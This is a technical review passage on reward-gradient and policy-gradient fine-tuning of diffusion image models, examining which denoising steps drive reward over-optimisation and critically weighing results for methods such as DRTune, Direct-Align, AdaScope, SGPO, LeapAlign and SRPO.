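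The direct-effect formula suggests why. If the LoRA weights shift the predicted noise by about the same amount at every step, the steps after σ = 0.1 contribute only about 1% of the direct change to the image. A shift learned for the small change it makes at the last step therefore has a much larger effect when the same weights are used at earlier steps. Real shifts will vary with the noise level, so the 1% is only a rough guide.

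The optimiser may make this worse. The gradient from a late step is small because it contains the factor σ_t/α_t, but AdamW rescales it, so the weights still move at the normal rate. The last-step gradient also has no term for what those weights do earlier in the chain, so any changes there are a side effect. The next batch of images includes these changes, and the reward model scores them, but the gradient contains no information about how to correct them.

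The claim that late steps are exposed can therefore mean either that a training signal from late steps tends to produce hacked models, or that the damage appears late in generation. Shen and colleagues' experiment addresses only the first meaning. Their late-trained model used its altered weights at every step, so the early steps may have contributed as much to the over-smoothed images as the late ones.

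Clark and colleagues used the switching test to study how fine-tuning spreads through the denoising chain, but did not apply it to the damage from over-optimisation. Repeating the test on an over-optimised model could show which steps cause that damage. If the unwanted gloss remained when only the last few steps used the fine-tuned weights, those steps would be producing it. If it disappeared, it would depend on changes earlier in the chain.

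### Where variety disappears

Loss of diversity is the clearest sign that late-step training can do damage early in generation. Jena and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore or HPSv2, passing gradients through only the last step. In one example, with six images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, the original SDXL varied the pose and the background. The model trained on PickScore scored higher but lost both kinds of variation.

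The last step cannot change the layout of an image, which includes pose and background. The late gradient must therefore have changed how the shared weights behave in the early steps, which determine which of the possible images the model produces. For this reason, Jena and colleagues argue that a method to preserve variety should act mainly on the early steps.

Their remedy supports this. It begins generation with the original model's predictions and gradually shifts to the fine-tuned model's, which restores much of the lost variety. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people also preferred the quality of its images to that of the fully fine-tuned model's. If the fine-tuned weights did most of their damage to texture in the late steps, where the remedy still uses them, quality should have improved less. The evidence is indirect, because judgements of overall quality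 also reflect composition, which depends on the early steps, where the remedy relies on the original model.

Lost variety and garish texture also have different causes. Jena and colleagues prove that, with no limit on what the model can represent, maximising the average reward puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring image for each prompt. This holds for any reward with one best image, even if that reward matches human preference perfectly, whereas bad texture requires an error in the reward model. Training earlier steps might reduce the pressure on texture but give the optimiser more direct control over which kinds of image the model still produces. Shen and colleagues' early/late test could not detect that trade-off, because annotators saw only one image from each model per prompt.

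### The pattern without reward gradients

Policy-gradient training can separate the role of the late steps from the role of the reward gradient. It uses only the reward model's score, not its gradient, so late steps do not benefit from a cleaner pixel gradient or a shorter product of Jacobians. Most policy-gradient methods give every step the same credit, the score of the finished image.

*Explore or Converge?* compares giving the final reward to the last step only, to the whole chain and to the middle steps only. Yan and colleagues conclude that a reward at the last step alone cannot support effective training, and *Do Less, Achieve More* reaches the same conclusion. In direct reward fine-tuning, by contrast, the last step alone is enough for DRaFT-1 to raise HPSv2 far above the original model's score.

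A likely reason is that late steps can make only small changes to the image. A policy-gradient method learns by trying random variations at a step and checking whether the score goes up. At the last step, those variations barely change the image, so nearly all the differences in score come from earlier steps and hide the last step's effect. A reward gradient gives an exact direction for every pixel without trial and error, even when the available change is tiny. If this is right, last-step training raises the score easily partly because it uses the gradient, and this ease is not a general property of late steps.

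Both papers nevertheless argue that late steps encourage hacking in policy-gradient training as well. *Do Less, Achieve More* introduces AdaScope, which trains only a window of steps. The window opens when the CLIP score of the one-step predictions stabilises and closes when their reward stops improving. On average it ran from step 5.3 to step 31.8. On a 50-step chain, the usual length for DDPO, that would leave out about the last 18 steps.

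Yan and colleagues added AdaScope to four methods that do not use reward gradients. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on simple animal prompts until the aesthetic score reached 7, then compared the other scores. Because training stopped at the same aesthetic score, differences in the other scores cannot come from one model having trained further. Each cell gives the result without AdaScope, then with it.

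| Method | Hours to reach 7 | ImageReward | PickScore | Diversity (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 12.3 → 5.16 | 0.97 → 1.03 | 21.4 → 21.7 | 0.581 → 0.672 |
| DPOK | 14.8 → 6.98 | 0.79 → 0.81 | 21.5 → 21.5 | 0.623 → 0.674 |
| D3PO | 19.7 → 13.5 | 0.89 → 0.76 | 21.7 → 21.6 | 0.620 → 0.665 |
| TDPO | 9.45 → 4.37 | −0.47 → 0.07 | 21.3 → 21.6 | 0.412 → 0.604 |

Diversity rose for all four methods, and it also rose when they were trained on PickScore until the score reached 22. In the table, ImageReward rose for three of the four methods and fell for D3PO. Training on fewer steps seems to have preserved diversity, generally without lowering reward.

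It is unclear how much of this comes from skipping the late steps, because AdaScope also skips about the first five. By Jena and colleagues' account, leaving the early steps out of training is the more obvious way to preserve variety. The ablation does not separate the two effects, because its fixed windows all start between steps 0 and 10 and end between steps 30 and 40. None of them runs to the end of the chain or covers only the late steps. The ablation also compares how fast the reward rises, which is weak evidence about hacking.

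The theoretical argument for stopping early has a similar gap. Yan and colleagues prove a formula for the correlation between noisy states at different steps and use it to argue that neighbouring states become more alike as generation proceeds. When the image values have variance 1, the correlation between neighbouring states is α_{t+1}/α_t, which depends only on the noise schedule. This ratio describes how little each late step changes the state, but it doesn't show whether those changes would please people or exploit the reward model.

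The flattening of the reward curve is also weak evidence, because it shows only that ordinary sampling gains little reward in the late steps. Training can change what those steps do. DRaFT-1 gains a great deal of reward from a gradient at the last step, although much of that gain may come through the earlier steps.

*Explore or Converge?* goes further and gives each part of the chain its own objective. Its method, SGPO, rewards early steps for moving away from the starting noise and late steps for staying close to the image that the original model would have produced. Middle steps receive the preference score plus a bonus for exploring. For its ablation, the paper trained each version on PickScore and recorded how long it took to reach 22.2. The paper uses the Inception Score in the table to measure diversity.

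| Stage objectives used | Aesthetic score | CLIP | Inception Score | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.310 | 0.239 | 21.91 | 10.41 |
| middle | 5.732 | 0.239 | 22.61 | 8.95 |
| early and middle | 5.765 | 0.241 | 23.49 | 6.81 |
| middle and late | 5.730 | 0.244 | 22.19 | 7.69 |
| all three | 5.808 | 0.244 | 23.92 | 6.59 |

The middle objective accounts for most of the rise in the aesthetic score. Adding the late objective raises the CLIP score by 0.003 to 0.005, which suggests slightly better prompt matching. Its effect on diversity is inconsistent. The Inception Score falls from 22.61 to 22.19 without the early objective and rises from 23.49 to 23.92 with it. If late-step hacking were a large problem in this setting, protecting the late steps should have had a clearer benefit. The late objective also pulls those steps towards the original model rather than just leaving them alone,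 so even the small gain may come from regularisation.

SGPO as a whole looks less hacked than its rivals at a similar reward. Yan and colleagues trained each method on the aesthetic predictor until the score was close to 6. By then, PickScore had fallen from the original model's 21.29 to 20.99 with DDPO but risen to 21.56 with SGPO. SGPO's images also stayed closer to the original model's, with an FID of 49.4 compared with 95.2 for DDPO. SGPO stopped at a slightly lower aesthetic score, 5.967 against 6.004, but that gap is too small to explain much of the difference in the other two metrics. As with AdaScope, the comparison changes the treatment of the whole chain at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the late steps.

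TDPO, a 2024 method meant to counter over-optimisation, did poorly in the same comparison. At an aesthetic score of 6.07, its ImageReward score had fallen from the original model's 0.916 to 0.676, and its LPIPS diversity from 0.646 to 0.517. Its FID, 101.4, was the highest of the methods tested. A competing team ran these tests, so poorly chosen settings could explain some of the gap. The figures cover only the end result, so they can't be used to tell which steps caused the damage.

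AdaScope and SGPO are not independent support for each other either, because all seven people who wrote the SGPO paper also worked on AdaScope. The two methods also disagree about where the late steps begin. Both track how quickly the CLIP score of the one-step prediction changes. AdaScope starts training when that rate settles, on the grounds that the structure has formed. SGPO's formula uses a similar settling point to mark the start of the late stage, where optimising for preference should stop.

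## Training the early steps: DRTune and Direct-Align

If training on late steps encourages reward hacking, an obvious remedy is to train the early steps too, when the composition of the image can still change. This is difficult because the gradient must pass through a long product of Jacobians between the finished image and an early step. DRTune (2024) removes the part of each Jacobian that makes the product explode. Direct-Align (2025) avoids the product by adding known noise to a finished image and then removing most of that noise exactly. Both methods can train the early steps, but neither eliminated reward hacking.

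### A linear path back through the chain

Wu and colleagues (2024) write a denoising step in a form that covers most samplers:

x_{t−1} = a_t x_t + b_t ε_θ(x_t, t) + c_t z

The sampler fixes the numbers a_t, b_t and c_t, and z is fresh random noise, which DDIM leaves out. The state x_t enters this formula twice, once copied forward and once as the network's input. DRTune puts a stop-gradient, written sg, on the network's input:

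x_{t−1} = a_t x_t + b_t ε_θ(sg(x_t), t) + c_t z

The model still generates exactly the same image, but gradients can now reach earlier steps only through the copied term. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

dx_{t−1}/dθ = a_t · dx_t/dθ + b_t · ∂ε_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ

The starting noise x_T does not depend on the weights, so applying this rule from the first step to the last gives a plain sum:

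∇_θ r ≈ Σ_t (a_1 a_2 ⋯ a_{t−1}) b_t · (∂r/∂x_0) · ∂ε_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ

Each matrix in the old product has become a single number. (Wu and colleagues print the inverse of the product a_1 a_2 ⋯, because their equation relates changes in the states. The gradient needs the product itself.) For DDIM, a_t is α_{t−1}/α_t, so the product is 1/α_{t−1} and step t gets the weight

−(σ_t/α_t − σ_{t−1}/α_{t−1})

This is the direct effect of a step on the finished image, which is small for late steps. DRTune therefore gives most of its weight to the early steps. In a DDIM chain that starts at σ = 0.995, the steps noisier than σ = 0.5 have about 94% of the total weight. In a flow-matching model, each step's weight is its length, so evenly spaced steps have equal weight. That is the same sum that Dou and colleagues obtained by replacing every Jacobian with the identity matrix.

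Because the terms are separate, DRTune can train any subset of steps. The output of an untrained step is a constant in the sum, so DRTune does not have to store that step's intermediate values. Wu and colleagues train K equally spaced steps and choose the starting point at random for each update. With 50 steps and K = 5, one update might train steps 3, 13, 23, 33 and 43. They found that K should grow with the length of the chain, and that training one step in ten worked well.

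DRTune also uses ReFL's shortcut of ending sampling at a random step near the finish and scoring the one-step prediction from there. Drawing this step from the last 40% of the chain worked best. The reward model therefore often scores an estimate of the final image instead of the image itself, a weakness that later methods address.

The stop-gradient makes the gradient biased. Suppose an early step darkens a faint blob, which causes the later steps to turn it into a dog instead of a rock. DRTune's gradient includes the darkening itself but omits its effect on what the later steps draw, because it treats all later network outputs as fixed. *Reward Score Matching* describes the full-chain gradient as unbiased, but in practice the biased one trained better. Adding the stop-gradient to AlignProp let it reach a similar reward in roughly half as many iterations.

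### Which rewards need the early steps

The clearest demonstration of DRTune's reach uses a reward for mirror symmetry. Wu and colleagues compare an image I with its own mirror image:

‖I − flip(I)‖_1 / std(I)

Lower values are better. Dividing by the standard deviation of the pixel values discourages the model from drawing a solid block of colour, and an added CLIP score keeps the image close to the prompt. Making a scene symmetrical usually requires moving objects, which late steps cannot do.

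In the equal-compute comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 described earlier, DRTune scored 0.0551 on symmetry, while the other five methods scored between 0.7250 and 0.7840. Wu and colleagues give no score for the original model, so it is unclear whether those five improved symmetry. AlignProp had the worst score even though it sends gradients far beyond the last few steps, which suggests that reaching the early steps is not enough if the gradient is hard to use.

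The symmetry reward is a formula, so there is no learned model of human taste to exploit. The test therefore measures how well each method can change the layout of an image, not how well it resists reward hacking. The methods differ much less on the other six rewards. The best competitor on each of those was a version of ReFL that trains one of the last 20 steps.

| Reward | DRTune | Best other method |
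|---|---|---|
| Symmetry (lower is better) | 0.0551 | 0.7250 |
| HPSv2.1 | 40.63 | 39.43 |
| PickScore | 0.2492 | 0.2491 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 10.360 | 9.911 |
| CLIP score | 0.3856 | 0.3844 |
| Compression error (lower is better) | 0.0038 | 0.0043 |
| Detection of unwanted books (lower is better) | 0.0001 | 0.0021 |

The two methods score almost the same on PickScore, probably because a method can gain most of the available score through colour and surface, which late steps can also change. If preference models mostly rewarded good composition, training the early steps should have helped more.

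DRTune's images have an average aesthetic score of 10.36 on a scale that ends at 10. People rating images on that scale could not produce such an average, so at least part of the score must be error. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an over-optimised model can have a very high aesthetic score and worse-looking images.

The book test is less clear. The prompts asked for some concept "and books", and the reward was higher when an object detector found no books. Removing an object changes the layout, yet ReFL nearly matched DRTune. Since all steps share weights, ReFL's late gradient may have changed the early steps too. Alternatively, ReFL may have learned to make small changes in the late steps that fooled the detector. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

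### What people thought of DRTune's images

For their user study, Wu and colleagues used DRTune to fine-tune the larger SDXL 1.0 on HPSv2.1, training 3 of 25 steps in each update. They called the result FDXL 1.0. Three participants compared images for each of 400 prompts, split evenly between photographs, paintings, concept art and anime. FDXL beat SDXL in 69% of comparisons on average. It won 37% against Midjourney v5.2, a commercial generator, but nearly tied with it on paintings.

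Its win rate over SDXL was lowest on photographs, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that its images were still less realistic than Midjourney's. They suggest bias in the reward model as a possible cause but do not resolve the problem. The weakness on photographs fits the other reports that optimising HPSv2 makes images more colourful and less photographic. People may welcome stronger colours in a painting but not in a photograph.

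The 69% can't be credited to early-step training alone, either. Wu and colleagues write that rewards computed by a neural network are very likely to lead to hacking, and that they avoided it in FDXL by "early stop". By this they apparently mean that they ended training before the images got worse. The run lasted 1,900 iterations. They also reduced the LoRA weights to 0.7 of their trained strength when generating images. A late-step method with the same precautions might have done as well, but they did not test one. The claim that DRTune gives better layouts and a more natural look than its rivals is based on example images.

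Later work supports the view that DRTune still needs protection against over-optimisation. In Kim and Sim's runs on Stable Diffusion 3, the model trained with DRTune had a slightly lower PickScore than the original model. Early stopping also remains in use, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a different method of reward training, calls it "an important practical safeguard".

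### Direct-Align: removing known noise exactly

DRTune has to run the chain to find out what an early step contributes. Shen and colleagues start from the other end. Direct-Align first generates an image x_0 without recording gradients, then draws noise ε and mixes the two:

x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

Ordinary one-step prediction now asks the network to estimate all of the noise, and at an early step the estimate is poor. But the training program has just drawn ε, so it knows the noise exactly. Direct-Align uses the network's estimate for only a small share of it, Δσ, and subtracts the true noise for the rest:

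x̂_0 = (x_t − Δσ ε_θ − (σ_t − Δσ) ε) / α_t

Substituting the mixing formula for x_t, the numerator becomes

α_t x_0 + σ_t ε − Δσ ε_θ − σ_t ε + Δσ ε = α_t x_0 + Δσ (ε − ε_θ)

and dividing by α_t gives

x̂_0 = x_0 + Δσ (ε − ε_θ) / α_t

The ordinary one-step prediction has the same form with σ_t in place of Δσ, so Direct-Align's error is smaller, at Δσ/σ_t times the ordinary error. The two methods would be identical if Δσ were equal to σ_t. With Δσ at zero, the predicted image would have no error, but the network would have no effect on it and so could not be trained.

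Take a single image value at a very noisy step, with α_t = 0.05 and σ_t = 0.95. Let the true value be 0.6 and the noise −1.0. The noisy state is then

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × (−1.0) = −0.92

Suppose that the network estimates the noise as −0.9, an error of only 0.1. The ordinary prediction is

(−0.92 + 0.95 × 0.9) / 0.05 = −1.3

which is nowhere near 0.6. With Δσ = 0.025, Direct-Align gives

(−0.92 + 0.025 × 0.9 + 0.925 × 1.0) / 0.05 = 0.55

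The error has fallen from 1.9 to 0.05, which is the factor of 38 that the formula predicts.

Shen and colleagues compared the two kinds of image on FLUX.1-dev. Direct-Align recovered the rough structure after only 5% of the denoising process, and after 25% its images were almost indistinguishable from the originals. A smaller Δσ gave better images. These results follow from the formula, because the recovered image is mostly a copy of x_0. The reward model therefore receives a clear picture, which ReFL could not provide at that stage, but the results don't show that the network has become better at predicting one.

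The method extends an idea from DRaFT-LV, which also adds noise to a finished image and removes it in one network call. DRaFT-LV does this only at the last, least noisy level. By subtracting most of the noise exactly, Direct-Align can do it at any level, and the gradient still passes through just one call:

∇_θ r = −(Δσ/α_t) · (∂r/∂x̂_0) · ∂ε_θ(x_t, t)/∂θ

Shen and colleagues also trained with real photographs, instead of model-generated images, as the starting image x_0. They report that this, combined with their modified reward, further improved realism, but they support the claim only with sample images.

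### The discount on late steps

For each image, Shen and colleagues add noise at several levels, score each recovered image and accumulate the gradients. A factor λ(t) gives less weight to the noise levels of late denoising steps. They describe it as a decaying discount that reduces reward hacking at those steps, but give no formula for it.

The algebra suggests another reason why the discount matters. FLUX.1-dev predicts velocity, and in a flow-matching model the error in the noise estimate is 1 − t times the error in the velocity. Since α_t is also 1 − t, the two cancel:

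x̂_0 = x_0 + Δσ (v − v_θ)

A change in the network's output therefore moves the recovered image by the same amount at every noise level, as long as Δσ stays fixed. An ordinary one-step prediction multiplies that change by t, which gives early steps more weight. Direct-Align removes this preference, and a discount such as λ(t) = t would restore it.

In the ablations described earlier, images looked more hacked when Shen and colleagues removed either the early-step training or the discount. These results are hard to weigh because the text gives no numbers. Shen and colleagues write that removing early-step training makes the reward resemble ReFL's, so that test may have replaced the recovery formula as well as the range of noise levels. The caption describes the ablation as one of SRPO, their complete method, which also changes the reward. If so, the ablation shows that the two components help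 alongside a better reward, but it is weaker evidence about Direct-Align on its own.

### Human ratings with an unchanged reward

The human study that tested ReFL and DRaFT-LV also tested Direct-Align on its own. Direct-Align used unmodified HPSv2.1 as the reward. The last three rows give the percentage of ratings that were Excellent.

| | FLUX.1-dev | Direct-Align |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (training reward) | 0.289 | 0.294 |
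| PickScore | 22.671 | 23.030 |
| ImageReward | 1.115 | 1.223 |
| Aesthetic predictor 2.5 | 5.867 | 6.032 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.292 | 4.373 |
| GenEval (prompt matching) | 0.678 | 0.668 |
| Excellent for realism | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Excellent for aesthetics | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| Excellent overall | 5.3 | 3.9 |

Five of the six automatic scores rose, including three preference scores that Direct-Align did not train on, but all three human measures fell. Moving training to earlier steps with an unchanged reward did not restore human preference. Shen and colleagues list Direct-Align among the methods that fell short of the original model in realism because of reward hacking. Their abstract, however, presents the method as a way to avoid over-optimisation at late steps.

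By the same calculation as for the other methods, the 2.3-point drop in realism is 1.5 to 3 standard errors, and the 1.4-point overall drop is 1 to 2.5. Under the rating guide, an image is Excellent overall only if it is Excellent on every quality, so a drop in realism alone can lower the overall figure.

Overall, Direct-Align did not improve on the original model and probably made its images look less real. It may still be better than ReFL, which used the same 16 GPU-hours and had lower ratings on all three measures. However, only the gap in aesthetics, 8.7% for Direct-Align against 6.6% for ReFL, is large enough to take seriously. The two methods also reached different rewards, 0.294 for Direct-Align and 0.298 for ReFL.

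The gradient formula offers a possible explanation. At every noise level, Direct-Align scores a picture that closely resembles x_0, so the reward gradient pushes early and late steps in nearly the same direction. If HPSv2.1 gives redder images higher scores, the early steps learn to make images redder too. A very noisy state could still turn into many different pictures, and training averages the gradients over all of them. Changes that suit only one picture tend to cancel out, but the push towards stronger colour is common to all of them and remains. Early steps may therefore learn invisible pixel patterns poorly but still learn a colour bias. Nobody seems to have tested this inference.

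Yan and colleagues go further and argue that giving every step the same final reward is itself a cause of reward hacking. They say a model that optimises the same score at every step finds shortcuts, such as repeated structures or exaggerated local patterns. They write mainly about policy-gradient training and do not test DRTune or Direct-Align. But if they are right, training more steps would not help unless those steps also had a more suitable objective.

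### Newer routes to the early steps

Several later methods look for a middle way between DRTune's plain sum and the full product of Jacobians. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LeapAlign*, replace the long chain with two leaps. They first generate an image normally, without gradients, and pick two noise levels at random, k and a lower one, j. One network call predicts x_j from x_k, and a second predicts x_0 from x_j. These predictions are rough, so LeapAlign corrects their values to match the real states:

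x_j = x̂_j + sg(x_j − x̂_j)

The right-hand side has the value of the real state, but gradients flow only through the prediction x̂_j. The same correction at the end lets the reward model score the actual finished image. The resulting gradient has three terms:

∂x_0/∂θ = −j · ∂v_θ(x_j)/∂θ − (k − j) · ∂v_θ(x_k)/∂θ + γ j(k − j) · (∂v_θ(x_j)/∂x_j) · ∂v_θ(x_k)/∂θ

The first two terms are direct effects, like those in DRTune. The third term, which DRTune discards, is the effect of the earlier call on the later one. The factor γ shrinks this term, which contains a single Jacobian. Liang and colleagues got the best results with γ = 0.3 when training FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1.

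LeapAlign's ablation suggests that discarding this term was not DRTune's main weakness. LeapAlign scored 0.4092 on HPSv2.1 with γ = 0.3 and 0.4064 with γ = 0, which removes the term, while DRTune scored 0.3882. Most of the improvement over DRTune must come from other changes, such as scoring the finished image or giving less weight to leaps that deviate from the real path.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, tested the first of these directly. Their framework, FlowBP, generates an image and stores the velocity at every step. It then adds up the steps again, recomputing only a few velocities with gradients and using stored values for the rest. This reproduces the original image exactly, so the reward model scores a finished picture. With this change alone, DRTune rose from 0.3920 to 0.4004 on HPSv2.1 and ReFL from 0.3930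 to 0.3993, and the other four scores rose as well.

The simplest version of FlowBP, Sparse, uses the same kind of sum as DRTune, with this exact reconstruction. The Bridge version adds one discounted Jacobian, and the Lagrange version makes LeapAlign's leaps more accurate by combining several velocities in each. The table gives results on FLUX.1-dev from both papers, with GenEval as a percentage.

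| Method | HPSv2.1, LeapAlign tests | GenEval, LeapAlign tests | HPSv2.1, FlowBP tests | GenEval, FlowBP tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.3078 | 65.4 | 0.3016 | 63.3 |
| ReFL (one late step) | 0.3852 | 70.1 | 0.3930 | 65.9 |
| DRaFT-LV (last step) | 0.3859 | below 71.0 | 0.3900 | 68.3 |
| DRTune (any steps) | 0.3882 | 71.0 | 0.3920 | 66.8 |
| LeapAlign (any steps) | 0.4092 | 74.2 | 0.4063 | 67.4 |
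| FlowBP-Sparse (any steps) | – | – | 0.4081 | 68.2 |
| FlowBP-Bridge (any steps) | – | – | 0.4119 | 68.8 |
| FlowBP-Lagrange (any steps) | – | – | 0.4134 | 69.9 |

On HPSv2.1, DRTune is about level with the two late-step methods in both sets of tests. Training the early steps should help more on GenEval, which checks the number, position and colour of objects. Liang and colleagues did find that LeapAlign scored higher on GenEval when its two noise levels could come from the whole range than when both had to come from the later half, with the rest of the method unchanged. They also report that ReFL and DRaFT-LV left layouts much as they were, while LeapAlign rearranged them.

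In the FlowBP tests, however, DRaFT-LV beats both DRTune and LeapAlign on GenEval, although it trains only the last step. The training prompts may explain the difference. Liang and colleagues trained on GenEval-style prompts for this comparison, which specify details such as the number of objects, while Wang and colleagues describe training on general prompts from HPDv2. Training the early steps may help most when the prompts call for a particular layout. The gaps of one or two points are also small for a benchmark with 553 prompts.

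### Did the newer methods avoid hacking?

Neither team measures reward hacking with human ratings. The closest test is an ablation by Liang and colleagues, who stop rewarding an image once its score passes a threshold. Raising that threshold from 0.55 to 0.95 lowered ImageReward from 1.510 to 1.389 and PickScore from 23.71 to 23.51. They conclude that optimising too aggressively harms performance on other rewards.

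But the training reward also fell, from 0.4092 to 0.4023, so this doesn't look like reward hacking. The loss function makes the result puzzling too, because the gradient for any image scoring below the threshold doesn't depend on the threshold's value. Thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 should therefore give almost identical training unless many images score above 0.75, which seems unlikely when the average after training is about 0.41. Yet ImageReward differed by almost 0.1 between the two settings. If the code matches the printed loss, much of this difference is probably variation between runs, and the difference is larger than the gap between DRTune and ReFL in the same paper.

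Wang and colleagues report in LeapAlign that the training reward sometimes collapsed when a leap ended far from the real image. This is unstable optimisation rather than reward hacking, which would raise the reward. The Lagrange version makes such large errors less likely.

Both papers instead rely on other reward models. PickScore and ImageReward rose for every method they tested that trains on the reward's gradient, including ReFL. The human study by Shen and colleagues is a reason to distrust that pattern, because ReFL and Direct-Align showed it there too while their human ratings fell. The newer runs also raised the reward much more. ReFL gained 0.009 on HPSv2.1 in that study, 0.077 in the LeapAlign tests and 0.091 in the FlowBP tests. These gains are not strictly comparable because prompts and settings differ, but there is little reason to assume that people would like the images better.

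*Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) mentions two other ways to handle the long denoising chain: Adjoint Matching, which computes the gradient with less memory, and reward training on models distilled to generate in a few steps. Both carry the same risk of reward hacking, and the paper warns that methods using the reward's gradient are more prone to it than those using only its value.

Liang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both cite Direct-Align, but neither team includes it as a baseline, so these papers contain no independent test of it. Its human ratings come from a single study by its own developers, who had an interest in it comparing well with the untouched model.

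## Changing the reward signal

Direct-Align reaches the early denoising steps, but this did not improve its human ratings. Shen and colleagues therefore pair it with a different reward, which subtracts one score from another. Other teams add several rewards together or build a reward model with fewer errors.

### One image, two prompts

HPSv2 and PickScore both score an image with a dot product:

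r(x) = f_img(x) · C

Here f_img(x) is the image's feature vector and C is the vector that the text encoder makes from the prompt. C stays fixed while the gradient flows back to the image, so a different text changes what training rewards. Shen and colleagues use this in Semantic Relative Preference Optimization (SRPO). They put a wanted phrase in front of the prompt to get C_1 and an unwanted phrase to get C_2, then train on the difference:

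r_SRP(x) = f_img(x) · (C_1 − C_2)

As an example, suppose that three numbers describe an image of a dog on a beach: how clearly it shows the dog and the beach, how red it is, and how much natural texture it has. Let the two text vectors be

"Realistic photo. A dog on a beach": C_1 = (4, 2, 3)
"CG render. A dog on a beach": C_2 = (4, 2, −1)

An image with features (1, 0.2, 0.5) scores 5.9 with the first text and 3.9 with the second, a difference of 2. If its redness rises from 0.2 to 0.8, both scores rise by 1.2 and the difference stays at 2. If its texture rises from 0.5 to 0.8 instead, the difference grows to 3.2. The bias towards red cancels in the difference because C_1 − C_2 = (0, 0, 4).

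The reward for showing the dog also cancels out. An image without a dog or a beach, with features (0, 0.2, 0.5), also gets a difference of 2. The relative reward therefore does little to make images match the prompt, and the model has to retain the ability to follow prompts that it learned in its original training.

The cancellation fails if redness affects the two scores differently. With C_1 = (4, 2.5, 3) and C_2 = (4, 1.5, −1), the difference is (0, 1, 4), so training still favours red images, though less strongly than with C_1 alone. The cancellation also fails if the two scores have different weights, which Shen and colleagues suggest as an option for balancing regularisation against training speed. Halving the penalty in the first example gives (2, 1, 3.5), which restores half the reward for matching the prompt and half the bias towards red.

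They also suggest a version modelled on classifier-free guidance:

(1 − k) C_2 + k C_1 = C_2 + k(C_1 − C_2)

This keeps one full copy of C_2, including its biases, and relies on a large k to outweigh them.

Subtraction also does not prevent invisible changes to an image from raising the reward, the kind of error that RSA-FT tries to reduce by smoothing. A faint pixel pattern that shifts the encoder's output towards more texture would raise r_SRP just as real texture does.

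This weakness is clearer in a variant for the aesthetic predictor, which takes no prompt. Shen and colleagues add a little noise to the image and subtract the noisy copy's score as the penalty. In the earlier toy reward, noise removed about 99% of the effect of invisible patterns but left the bias towards brightness unchanged. Subtracting the noisy score therefore cancels the brightness bias and keeps nearly all of the effect of invisible patterns, whereas smoothing does the opposite. As evidence for this variant, they report sample images that show less hacking.

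### Reward and penalty at different steps

Direct-Align recovers a clean image by removing a small share of the noise with the network's estimate and the rest exactly. SRPO can also run that small step in reverse, adding estimated noise instead of removing it. Shen and colleagues call this inversion. They write the known terms as constants, and filling them in gives

denoising: x̂_0 = x_0 + Δσ (ε − ε_θ) / α_t
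inversion: x̂_0 = x_0 + Δσ (ε_θ − ε) / α_t

The network's output ε_θ has the opposite sign in the second line, so a change to the weights that makes the recovered image redder in the first line makes it less red in the second. Training can therefore maximise the wanted score on the denoised image and the unwanted score on the inverted one, because the change of sign turns the unwanted score into a penalty.

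The two terms no longer have to share a denoising step. Shen and colleagues separate them because they find that hacking occurs mainly at the late steps, although they do not say which term they use at which steps. The drawback, in principle, is that a shared bias no longer cancels within a single step. Training might push one step towards redder images and another towards less red ones, with the shared weights averaging the two. In their ablation, inversion gave slightly better realism and texture than direct subtraction, but direct subtraction remained competitive and also works with training methods that cannot run inversion.

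### SRPO on FLUX.1-dev

The human study that evaluated Direct-Align also evaluated SRPO, with HPSv2.1 as the underlying reward model. The second row of the table compares each image's HPSv2.1 score for "Realistic photo" with its score for "CG Render". The values are too large to be raw differences between scores of about 0.29, so they are presumably rescaled.

| | FLUX.1-dev | Direct-Align | SRPO |
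|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.289 | 0.294 | 0.289 |
| "Realistic photo" against "CG Render" | 0.463 | 0.448 | 0.505 |
| PickScore | 22.671 | 23.030 | 23.040 |
| ImageReward | 1.115 | 1.223 | 1.118 |
| Aesthetic predictor 2.5 | 5.867 | 6.032 | 6.194 |
| DeQA (image quality) | 4.292 | 4.373 | 4.275 |
| GenEval (prompt matching) | 0.678 | 0.668 | 0.665 |
| Excellent for realism (%) | 8.2 | 5.9 | 38.9 |
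| Excellent for aesthetics (%) | 9.8 | 8.7 | 40.5 |
| Excellent overall (%) | 5.3 | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Training time (GPU-hours) | – | 16 | 5.3 |

The overall gain of 24 points in the human ratings is more than ten standard errors, even assuming that the five raters of each image always agree, so chance cannot explain it. Shen and colleagues describe a 3.7-fold increase in realism and a 3.1-fold improvement in aesthetics, but these figures count only the increase over the baseline. The rates themselves are 4.7 and 4.1 times the original model's.

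The exact percentages depend on which models were compared. Under the rating guide, raters marked an image down for faults "compared to other images", so including a much more realistic model could have lowered the other models' scores.

### Less hacking or a new target?

SRPO differs from Direct-Align by subtracting a penalty and targeting realism. Raters judged realism, marking images down for oily surfaces, over-saturated colours, unnatural highlights on edges and overly even texture. These flaws are typical signs of reward hacking, but a model that had simply learned to make pictures look like photographs would also avoid them.

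The size of the gain suggests that much of it came from the new target. Undoing all of Direct-Align's damage would recover only the 1.4 points lost overall and return the model to 5.3%. To gain the other 24 points, the model had to produce images that people like better than the original model's, and the obvious source of that improvement is the request for realism.

The overall rating also depends on realism, because an image must be Excellent on every quality to be rated Excellent overall. About 65% of the FLUX.1-dev images rated Excellent for realism were also rated Excellent overall. At that rate, SRPO's 38.9% for realism would give about 25% overall, which is most of the actual 29.4%. The rise in aesthetics is better evidence of a broad improvement, because raters judged aesthetics without reference to the prompt. However, raters may also find an image more attractive because it looks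 real.

The unchanged HPSv2.1 score is weak evidence about hacking. SRPO trained on a difference that cancels most of what HPSv2.1 normally rewards, so over-optimisation would show up in that difference, which did rise. Shen and colleagues nevertheless interpret the flat score as immunity to score inflation. The score is more informative about the limits of HPSv2.1 as a metric, because it stayed flat while Excellent ratings increased more than fivefold. DeQA fell slightly despite the same increase.

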